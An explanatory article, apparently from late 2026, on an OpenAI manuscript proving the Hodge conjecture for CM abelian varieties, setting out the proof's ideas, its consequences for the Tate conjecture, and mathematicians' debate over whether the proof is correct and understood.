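The proof runs to about 3,900 lines of source text. As of 11 October it had no Lean version, so mathematicians had to check it by reading it.

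### Why complex multiplication makes the Hodge classes explicit

One can list the Hodge classes on a CM abelian variety by counting, whereas on most varieties it is hard even to tell which classes are Hodge classes.

Suppose that A has dimension g and no smaller abelian varieties inside it. Its extra symmetries form a CM field E, a number system of degree 2g. E has 2g embeddings in the complex numbers, which come in g conjugate pairs. With complex coefficients, H¹(A) splits into 2g lines, one for each embedding, and each line has type (1,0) or (0,1). Conjugate lines have opposite types, so the lines of type (1,0) correspond to one embedding from each pair. This set of embeddings is called the CM type of A. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (October 2026) defines complex multiplication by this splitting into pieces of rank 1 and describes it as the easiest way to write down a Hodge decomposition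 explicitly.

Products of 2p of these lines span the classes of degree 2p, giving one new line for each set of 2p embeddings. That line has type (p,p) if exactly half of the embeddings in the set belong to the CM type, in which case the set is called balanced.

Rationality is also a condition on sets. The Galois group (the symmetries of the algebraic numbers) permutes the embeddings, and a rational subspace that includes one line must include every line the group moves it to. A set therefore contributes to the Hodge classes exactly when it stays balanced under every Galois symmetry. The number of such sets is the rank of the Hodge classes.

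The same count works for products such as E×E, where E is the elliptic curve with τ = i. The four lines are dz₁, dz̄₁, dz₂ and dz̄₂. The only Galois symmetry that matters is complex conjugation, which exchanges dz with dz̄ in both factors at once. Four of the six pairs of lines are balanced, and conjugation keeps all four balanced, so the rank is 4, which agrees with the result from the quadratic equation for τ.

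If the second curve has √−2 in place of i, another Galois symmetry changes the sign of i but not of √−2. It moves the pair {dz₁, dz̄₂} to {dz̄₁, dz̄₂}, which is not balanced. Only {dz₁, dz̄₁} and {dz₂, dz̄₂} remain, so the rank drops to 2.

Weil classes also fit this description. Let A be a four-dimensional example whose field E contains i. Four of E's eight embeddings send i to i, and the other four send it to −i. Every Galois symmetry either preserves these two sets or swaps them. If the CM type contains two embeddings from each set, both sets are therefore always balanced, and they give a two-dimensional space of Weil classes. The classes in H² that come from subvarieties correspond to conjugate pairs of embeddings. Neither set contains a conjugate pair, so multiplying those classes can't produce these Weil classes.

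### The reduction to Weil classes

A complete list of the Hodge classes shows which classes matter, but it does not provide any subvarieties. *Hodge classes on abelian varieties* (Milne, 2022) uses ideas of Deligne and Yves André to prove that every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety can be expressed in terms of classes from H² and "split" Weil classes.

These Weil classes belong to other abelian varieties and are pulled back to A along maps from A. "Split" is a condition on a form that measures how the symmetries interact with the geometry. The symmetries can come from any CM field, so these classes are more general than those Weil built from i or another imaginary quadratic number. Pulling back a combination of subvarieties gives another combination of subvarieties, so it would be enough to prove that all split Weil classes are algebraic.

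Deligne used the same classes to prove that Hodge classes on abelian varieties are absolutely Hodge. Every variety of split Weil type belongs to a connected family in which at least one member has algebraic Weil classes. Principle B, a result in Deligne (1982), *Hodge cycles on abelian varieties*, implies that if these classes are absolutely Hodge on one member of such a family, they are absolutely Hodge on all the others.

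The argument does not transfer algebraicity between members of the family in the same way, because a subvariety of one member may not extend to nearby members. Milne shows that Alexander Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Lefschetz type would fill this gap and imply the Hodge conjecture for every abelian variety, but that conjecture is also open.

Fumio Hazama found a different reduction, in which it is enough to prove the conjecture for classes of type (2,2) on all CM abelian varieties. *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026), dated September, proves that every rational class of type (2,2) on these varieties comes from an analytic object that plays roughly the part line bundles play for H². For line bundles on a projective variety, the step from analytic to algebraic is automatic, but for these objects it was still missing.

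### What Markman's theorem had settled

Markman's work on Weil classes implies the Hodge conjecture for every abelian fourfold, with or without CM. In *The Hodge conjecture for Weil fourfolds with discriminant 1 via singular OG6-varieties* (2025), Floccari and Fu gave another proof for one class of Weil's fourfolds. They later extended the result to all powers of those fourfolds (products of one fourfold with itself any number of times). In September 2026, *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* proved the Hodge conjecture for all powers of CM fourfolds.

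A power of an abelian fourfold can have any dimension divisible by four, but it is built from a single fourfold. The general CM case is much larger. Hazama's reduction concerns classes of low degree and Milne's concerns split Weil classes, but both involve varieties of every dimension. Even a complete understanding of fourfolds would therefore leave most of the CM case open.

### The new argument

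OpenAI's manuscript begins with another reduction. One can write a CM type as a row of signs, with + for an embedding in the type and − for its conjugate. Consider four types with two conjugate pairs each, and write one sign per pair:

v₁ = (+,+), v₂ = (−,−), v₃ = (+,−), v₄ = (−,+).

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two in each column, so v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄. Swapping the entries in one column of the first pair of rows gives the second pair. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are abelian varieties with these CM types, the relation gives a Hodge class of type (2,2) on their product. If we take a line from each of A₁ and A₂, and the conjugate line from each of A₃ and A₄, exactly two of the four lines have type (1,0) at every embedding.

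The manuscript shows that a chain of such swaps connects every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety to these four-factor classes. According to Xie, the manuscript presents this part as a modest advance on earlier work by Hazama, André, Milne and others.

The remaining step is to find subvarieties for the four-factor classes, which the manuscript does using surfaces. If a surface S has maps to all four abelian varieties, its image in their product is a subvariety. The maps also give S a one-form from each variety. If the product of the forms from A₁ and A₂ with the complex conjugates of those from A₃ and A₄ has a nonzero integral over S, the class of the image has a component in the direction of the Hodge class. The symmetries of the abelian varieties are algebraic, so they can isolate this component and produce the remaining classes of the same kind.

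The surfaces are ball quotients, made from the unit ball in two complex dimensions by gluing together points related by a discrete group of symmetries. The one-forms come from theta series, a kind of highly symmetric function from number theory.

The hard part is showing that the integral is non-zero for the required pattern of signs. Xie calls the method "fixed-input variation" and found no precedent for it. The surface and the arithmetic data in the theta series stay fixed while one continuous parameter changes. The manuscript uses the integral's continuous dependence on this parameter to keep the integral away from zero. Rational values of the parameter lie arbitrarily close to any real value, so the variation can end at a rational value with the right signs, where the abelian varieties have CM.

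This avoids the difficulty with Deligne's method. Deligne moved a class through a family of varieties, and nobody knew how to move a subvariety along with it. In OpenAI's proof, only a number has to be preserved as the variety changes, and the surface gives a subvariety at the end.

The one-forms must also come from maps to the right abelian varieties. Every map from S to an abelian variety passes, up to a translation, through a single one called the Albanese variety of S, so the proof has to find the prescribed CM varieties among its factors. It does this with arithmetic at a suitable prime q, where certain operators on the Albanese variety of a related moduli space satisfy

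Φ³ − D₁Φ² + qD₂Φ − q³D₃ = 0.

The power of q in the relevant eigenvalue of Φ determines a sign in the CM type. The proof does not need Jonathan Rogawski's classification of automorphic forms on unitary groups in three variables, a large theory that mathematicians would normally use for this problem.

### Where an error could be

The argument depends on signs throughout, and if the sign conventions in its different parts disagreed, the proof could produce maps to abelian varieties with the wrong CM type. Xie identifies three places to check for this, and also singles out the claim that the integral stays non-zero by continuity. For each problem in the survey, an AI system read the proof and compared its ideas with earlier work, though not always with a fresh search of the literature. Xie then compared the statements and some of the arguments with the manuscripts. The survey can therefore help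 find the delicate steps, but it does not replace a specialist's line-by-line reading.

The proof is fairly self-contained. It does not cite a withdrawn OpenAI paper on eightfolds, so the withdrawal does not affect it. OpenAI's other papers on the same problem use the CM theorem, but its proof does not depend on them. By contrast, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers depends on two other papers from the same release.

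### The Tate conjecture over finite fields

The theorem also matters for varieties over finite fields. These varieties have no complex coordinates or Hodge types, but they do have the Frobenius map, which raises every coordinate to the power q, where q is the number of elements in the field. Frobenius multiplies the class of a subvariety of codimension p by q^p. John Tate conjectured the converse, that any class with this property is a combination of classes of subvarieties, with coefficients in the ℓ-adic numbers.

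Every abelian variety over a finite field has CM. After a finite extension of the field, and up to a map with finite kernel, it is the reduction of a CM abelian variety over the complex numbers, much as an equation can be reduced modulo a prime. The complex variety's subvarieties reduce along with it. This does not immediately prove Tate's conjecture, because a variety over a finite field can have classes that do not come from any single complex variety.

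Milne (2022) explains in *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* that the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties implies both the Tate conjecture and Grothendieck's standard conjectures for abelian varieties over finite fields. This requires the Hodge conjecture for the whole class of CM abelian varieties, which OpenAI's theorem covers. Xie also lists among the consequences the Hodge standard conjecture, a statement about the signs of intersection numbers, for abelian varieties in every characteristic.

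Part of this was already known. The number theorist Broe had proved the full Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields, according to the November 2026 paper *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* had deduced that, for powers of abelian varieties of dimension at most four, the number of independent algebraic classes equals the order of a pole of the zeta function, which one can find by counting points. OpenAI's theorem, together with Milne's, extends this to every dimension.

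The implication is specific to finite fields. Over number fields, the usual way to derive the Tate conjecture from the Hodge conjecture also requires the Mumford–Tate conjecture, which relates the symmetries of the Hodge classes to those of the Galois group.

The result also has a consequence for the general Hodge conjecture over the complex numbers, which predicts when larger pieces of cohomology come from subvarieties of a given codimension. Hazama proved that the ordinary conjecture for all CM abelian varieties implies the general one for the same varieties, and Abdulali (2006) gave a simpler proof in *Hodge structures of CM-type*.

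### What remains open

Most abelian varieties do not have CM. In each dimension, abelian varieties form continuous families, and only countably many members have CM. Markman's theorem covers the others up to dimension four, but no comparable theorem exists for all abelian varieties of higher dimension.

CM varieties are nevertheless dense in these families, and also in Weil's families, but taking limits may not reach the remaining members, because the subvarieties may become more and more complicated. The members of a family on which a given Hodge class is algebraic form a countable union of closed subsets, with more subsets appearing as one allows subvarieties of higher degree. If the degrees were uniformly bounded, finitely many of these subsets would contain all the CM members, and by density they would fill the whole family. Without such a bound, each CM member could require a new subset,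 and then the theorem would imply nothing about the other members.

Beyond abelian varieties, the conjecture remains open for most kinds of variety. CM provides a simple rule for counting the Hodge classes, as well as many maps between varieties, but a general fourfold has neither. For example, the CM theorem doesn't explain why the Künneth components of the diagonal in X×X should be algebraic for every X.

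### Comparison with the September reports

The theorem supports the conjecture, whereas the rumour Cao repeated was that OpenAI had probably found a counterexample. It applies to Mumford's fourfold, the CM example that led Weil to doubt the conjecture. Any counterexample among abelian varieties would therefore have to be one without CM, where the Hodge classes are harder to determine. The proof has to cover infinitely many varieties at once, so the method was also unlike the brute-force search for a counterexample that 凤凰网 had imagined.

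The result also falls well short of the headline in which Palazzolo reported that OpenAI was close to solving a Millennium problem. Proving a special case does not meet the Clay Institute's conditions or show that a full solution is near. Markman's theorem, for example, had already settled the conjecture for all abelian varieties of dimension four, but not for other varieties of that dimension.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have said publicly that the CM theorem was the "substantial progress" of 10 September, but it would fit the phrase well. The theorem is a major result on a Millennium problem, and OpenAI produced it outside the procedure it used for nearly everything else. Palazzolo's source had also named the Hodge conjecture almost three weeks before the release, which makes it more likely that the source knew about real work on the conjecture, even if a full solution did not follow as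 soon as employees expected.

The zeta function theorem fits the phrase too. It also concerns a Millennium problem, and it is the only other result from outside the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari calling it "a very strong intermediate result". Its manuscript is dated 30 September, but the theorem may have been discovered earlier. On 10 September, OpenAI could have meant either theorem, or an unpublished approach to one of the problems.

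## How the October result was received

The CM theorem was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, and few of the first reactions were about it. Mathematicians responded mainly to the size of the release. When they singled out a theorem, it was usually one from their own field or the one about the zeros of the zeta function.

The New York Times reported on the mood on 8 October, in an article that also ran as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). It opens with Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, saying that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". He was probably talking about the result on the zeta function, because the only result named in the newspaper's AI-generated summary is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which states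 that the function's non-trivial zeros all lie at least some fixed distance to the left of the line with real part 1.

OpenAI's manuscript proves this with 7/8 as the limit. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that became narrower higher up, so they could not rule out zeros with real parts as close to 1 as one liked. A fixed limit has an immediate consequence for prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, then for some constant C and all large x

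|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C·x^(7/8)·log x.

The full Riemann hypothesis would replace 7/8 by 1/2, but mathematicians had been unable to prove such a bound with any exponent below 1.

The CM theorem was less surprising to specialists because they had recently seen progress in the same direction, when Markman settled the Hodge conjecture for abelian fourfolds in 2025. It was also harder to explain to newspaper readers, most of whom know what a prime number is but would need several definitions to understand what a Hodge class on a CM abelian variety is.

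The ranking lasted until 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which made the 7/8 limit obsolete. The CM theorem received its most prominent press coverage a week later.

### The first impressions on Proofs and Prompts

The website Proofs and Prompts asked mathematicians for short reactions and published them as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The page went up on 8 October, and the hosts planned to keep it open for another week. Anyone could contribute by email. The hosts printed names but no affiliations or career stages, to make clear that "we are all in this together".

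They described the result as a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". It isn't reliable as a survey because the contributors chose themselves, and people whose favourite problem had just been solved had more reason to write than people whose field the release hardly touched. Without affiliations, readers can't easily tell how many contributors know any Hodge theory. Nobody could have read more than a few of the 722 manuscripts in two days, so the reactions are mostly to the list of solved problems.

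None of the first six contributors mentions the Hodge conjecture. The number theorist Tim Santens, whose field is the closest to it, wrote about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result he had thought was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu went straight to the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems of his field there.

Roman Sauer recognised his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick is to replace a manifold with a certain measurable object from ergodic theory, and he also recognised two papers that build on it. Other mathematicians could recognise familiar work in the CM proof. Its first part extends the work of Hazama, André and Milne, so people who know those papers would have somewhere to start reading it.

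Henry Wilton was much more hostile. He cared about more than a dozen of the problems, and after a quick look he found that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". He objected that OpenAI had named no authors, had not submitted the papers to journals, and had not shared how it chose the problems or how often its model failed.

OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it had tried, but that figure does not apply to the CM proof, which was produced outside the standard procedure. The company has not disclosed how many attempts it made or how much help the model had, so Wilton's complaint was fully justified for this theorem.

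### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

The Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) the day after the release, and Tao reposted it on his blog. The association rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

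The association's most specific charge was that OpenAI had ignored its own advisers. It said the advisory group AGMAI had begun its first advice by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a different impression in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), writing that OpenAI had released the results on the group's recommendation.

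The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI already had many results when the group began its work, so AGMAI could have opposed such tests and still preferred publishing the existing results to keeping them secret.

Aaronson criticized the association's statement. He pointed out that many people on social media had mocked the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and he imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those new identities. He considered it untenable to demand that nobody use AI on open problems, because anyone may solve them, even "a hated corporation", and because nobody could enforce such a rule once ordinary subscribers have similar models. He also said that the demand comes with no argument that it would serve the public, as opposed to mathematicians' careers.

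That last point is a little unfair. The association does appeal to the public interest, since it says that the norms of research keep mathematics trustworthy, but it doesn't explain how solving a problem violates those norms. Aaronson doesn't defend OpenAI's conduct in general. He wants mathematicians to hold the companies' "feet to the fire", both within mathematics and over the much larger risks of AI.

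The disputed sentence fits the Hodge conjecture particularly badly, because the Clay Mathematics Institute openly invites people to solve it by offering a prize. Mathematicians had also asked for the CM case less formally, by proving theorems that assume it. Milne, for example, derived the Tate conjecture over finite fields from it, so everyone in the field could see that a proof would be welcome. The association has a stronger case when it objects to the way OpenAI published, with hundreds of files on one day and nobody responsible for explaining any of them.

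### Dongryul Kim and the Financial Times

The clearest public reaction to the CM theorem came from Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London whose work it had changed. The Financial Times interviewed him for an article published on 28 November. Two Russian outlets summarised the article the same day, the news site Vesti in *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* (Mamrov, 2026) and the online newspaper Vek in *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026).

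Kim said that OpenAI's theorem had simplified his research by removing some technical difficulties. From a purely mathematical point of view, he was glad someone had solved the problem. But almost eight weeks after the proof's release, he did not know whether anyone understood it, and he thought this put everyone in a very strange position.

Kim can use the theorem without understanding its proof. Number theorists had long worked around the missing result with substitutes such as Deligne's absolutely Hodge classes. These behave like algebraic classes in many arguments, but they don't come with subvarieties, which one could reduce modulo a prime. Once every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety is known to be algebraic, an argument about these varieties can use subvarieties directly instead of these substitutes.

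The new argument, however, is only as reliable as the theorem. Mamrov reported that the proof had not yet passed verification, and Vek reported that nobody had conclusively confirmed it. If the proof turned out to contain a serious gap, a paper that had dropped the detour would have to restore it.

### A correct proof and an understood one

Kim's doubt is about understanding, while the two outlets' caveat is about correctness. Unusually, both questions were unsettled for the CM proof.

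A Lean check establishes that a proof is correct, meaning that every step follows from the steps before it. A person who understands the proof can explain why the theorem is true, which idea is central, where each assumption is needed, and what else the same method might prove.

People can largely understand a proof and still be unsure that it is correct. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, recounts that in 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had problems, which he believed he had fixed, but it grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026.

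The Riemann hypothesis is the opposite case. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof without an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. So the theorem is established, but Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts the proof's length at 250,000 pages and says mathematicians are still trying to make sense of it.

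The CM proof had no such certificate in October, and the reports of 28 November still described it as unconfirmed. This makes Kim's remark more worrying than it would be about the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can be sure of a theorem if nobody understands its proof and no computer has checked it.

The manuscript is short by comparison, so length is not the main obstacle. The difficulty may be similar to that of another manuscript from the release, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on that conjecture for much of her career and spent the first evening with the proof. She found that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and that one claim was scattered over the whole paper, so she had to ask an AI model to put it together. She wrote of the proof's central construction, "It's not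 the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness."

Her paper had a Lean certificate, so she could puzzle over it without worrying that it was wrong. The CM proof has no certificate, so when readers meet a strange step, they can't tell whether it is a new idea or a mistake.

A computer may settle the question of correctness first. Quanta Magazine reported on 11 November that AI systems could now translate ordinary proofs into formal ones on a large scale. Anthropic took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and two months later could do it in 30 hours. In early November the company Axiom Math announced formal versions of the Stacks Project, an enormous online textbook of algebraic geometry, and of the Weil conjectures. The CM proof uses standard tools from the same part of mathematics, including Néron models and crystalline cohomology, so a Lean version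 should be easier to produce now than it would have been in October.

### Whether understanding will follow

Many mathematicians expect to learn from the proofs, given time. Nicholas Williams, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, expected it to take a while to digest all the papers, and Wilton spoke of months of work. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, and that the race to understand them had just started. He has no doubt that once mathematicians grasp the ideas they will do new things with them, some of practical value. Moshkovitz, despite her complaints, thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

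Someone who knew why the integral at the centre of the CM theorem's proof stays non-zero could judge whether a similar argument works for some abelian varieties without CM.

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, makes a less optimistic argument in his April essay *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026). He once put his best theorem on the last slide of a talk without writing down a proof, hoping that some young mathematician would work it out. He later decided this had been foolish, because by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

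OpenAI did publish a proof, so the cases differ, but the incentive is similar. A mathematician who spends a year making the CM proof readable will get credit for the exposition but not the theorem, which matters greatly to anyone looking for a job.

Navier–Stokes is a more encouraging case, since Lei and Ren had simplified OpenAI's proof within three months. But that was a Millennium Prize Problem, and the October release contained hundreds of results that also need simplifying. The CM theorem should get more attention than most of them, because mathematicians like Kim have papers that depend on it and the Hodge conjecture is famous enough to attract readers.

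Others think that waiting for understanding concedes too much. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers and mathematicians Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that an argument is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By this standard, the Lean file for the Riemann hypothesis is not a proof. They admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, but argue that human readers can usually repair these because they share the background.

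Awkwardly, the definition means that a text could become a proof years after someone wrote it, without any change to the text. It also does little to help Kim decide whether he may use the theorem, since that depends on whether the theorem is true. But De Toffoli and Duede also describe what mathematicians want from a proof, and in this respect the CM manuscript has an advantage over Alpöge's code. The manuscript is an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and Xie could pick out its main new idea within days.

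Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, took a position between these views. According to Mamrov, she told the Financial Times that the Riemann proof was in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. The same is true of the CM proof, which draws on work by Deligne, Milne and Hazama. Caraiani added that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as what is true, and that their job had never been only to prove results.

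### How specialists cite the theorem

Some specialists had begun to treat the CM theorem as established before the Financial Times article came out. In *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*, from November, Matt Broe and Ruofan Jiang review what is known about the Hodge and Tate conjectures. They write without caveat that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties "was proved", and that the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields follows.

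The paper's reference for the proof also illustrates Wilton's complaint about missing authors. Most of the paper's reference labels combine the authors' initials and the year, but this one is only "26". A 2026 manuscript without named authors would have that label, so the manuscript is very probably OpenAI's.

The acknowledgement is notable because Broe was one of the people whose results OpenAI had surpassed. His theorem about fourfolds over finite fields is now a special case of a consequence of the CM theorem.

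Still, if OpenAI's proof failed, Broe and Jiang would only have to change a sentence in their introduction, whereas Kim might have to change an argument. Broe and Jiang's theorem concerns fourfolds over function fields, which one can picture as families of abelian varieties varying along a curve over a finite field. Each member over a finite field has CM, but the family as a whole usually does not, so the CM theorem can't settle this case. Instead, they lift a fourfold from characteristic p to the complex numbers, keeping its symmetries, and then apply Markman's theorem.

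### What became of the September reports

In October, The Straits Times noted in its summary that the released results do not solve any Millennium problem. This indirectly answered the earlier claim that OpenAI was close to solving a second Millennium problem. Readers who remembered the September headlines could conclude that the predicted solution had not arrived, or at least that OpenAI had not published it.

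In November the two Russian outlets described the Hodge result accurately. Mamrov called it a special case of the conjecture, and Vek gave the full name of the CM case. But neither outlet connected it with the September reports in SecurityLab and iXBT, which had told Russian readers that OpenAI was close to solving the Hodge conjecture. They did not say whether the CM theorem was what The Information's source had been talking about, or whether OpenAI was still working on the rest of the conjecture.

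The headlines were again less careful than the articles. Vesti's headline says that mathematicians could not understand AI's proofs of the "theorems of the century", although Kim had expressed doubt about only one proof. Vek's headline is milder, saying that mathematicians do not always understand the proofs AI finds. The article's introduction, however, claims that specialists often cannot check whether such proofs are correct, although the article later reports that members of the Lean community were fully confident in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

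### The position in early December 2026

The full Hodge conjecture still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026. The evidence is indirect but consistent. In November, Broe and Jiang still described it as a conjecture with a list of known cases. De Toffoli and Duede, writing after 20 November, reviewed the year's AI breakthroughs and named Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as the Millennium problems among them, but not Hodge.

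If OpenAI's proof is correct, the Hodge conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties of every dimension. It is known for all abelian varieties of dimension up to five. Markman's theorem covers these because Tankeev, Moonen and Zarhin had already reduced the problem in those dimensions to Weil classes on fourfolds. The open cases among abelian varieties would then be those without CM, of dimension six or more.

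The proof of the CM theorem was public, and specialists were citing it, but as of 28 November the press still described it as unconfirmed.

By then most of the attention had moved to the Riemann hypothesis. Forshaw reported on 4 December that the Clay Mathematics Institute was still deciding whether to award a prize for Alpöge's proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The decision will also affect anyone who uses AI to settle the rest of the Hodge conjecture.
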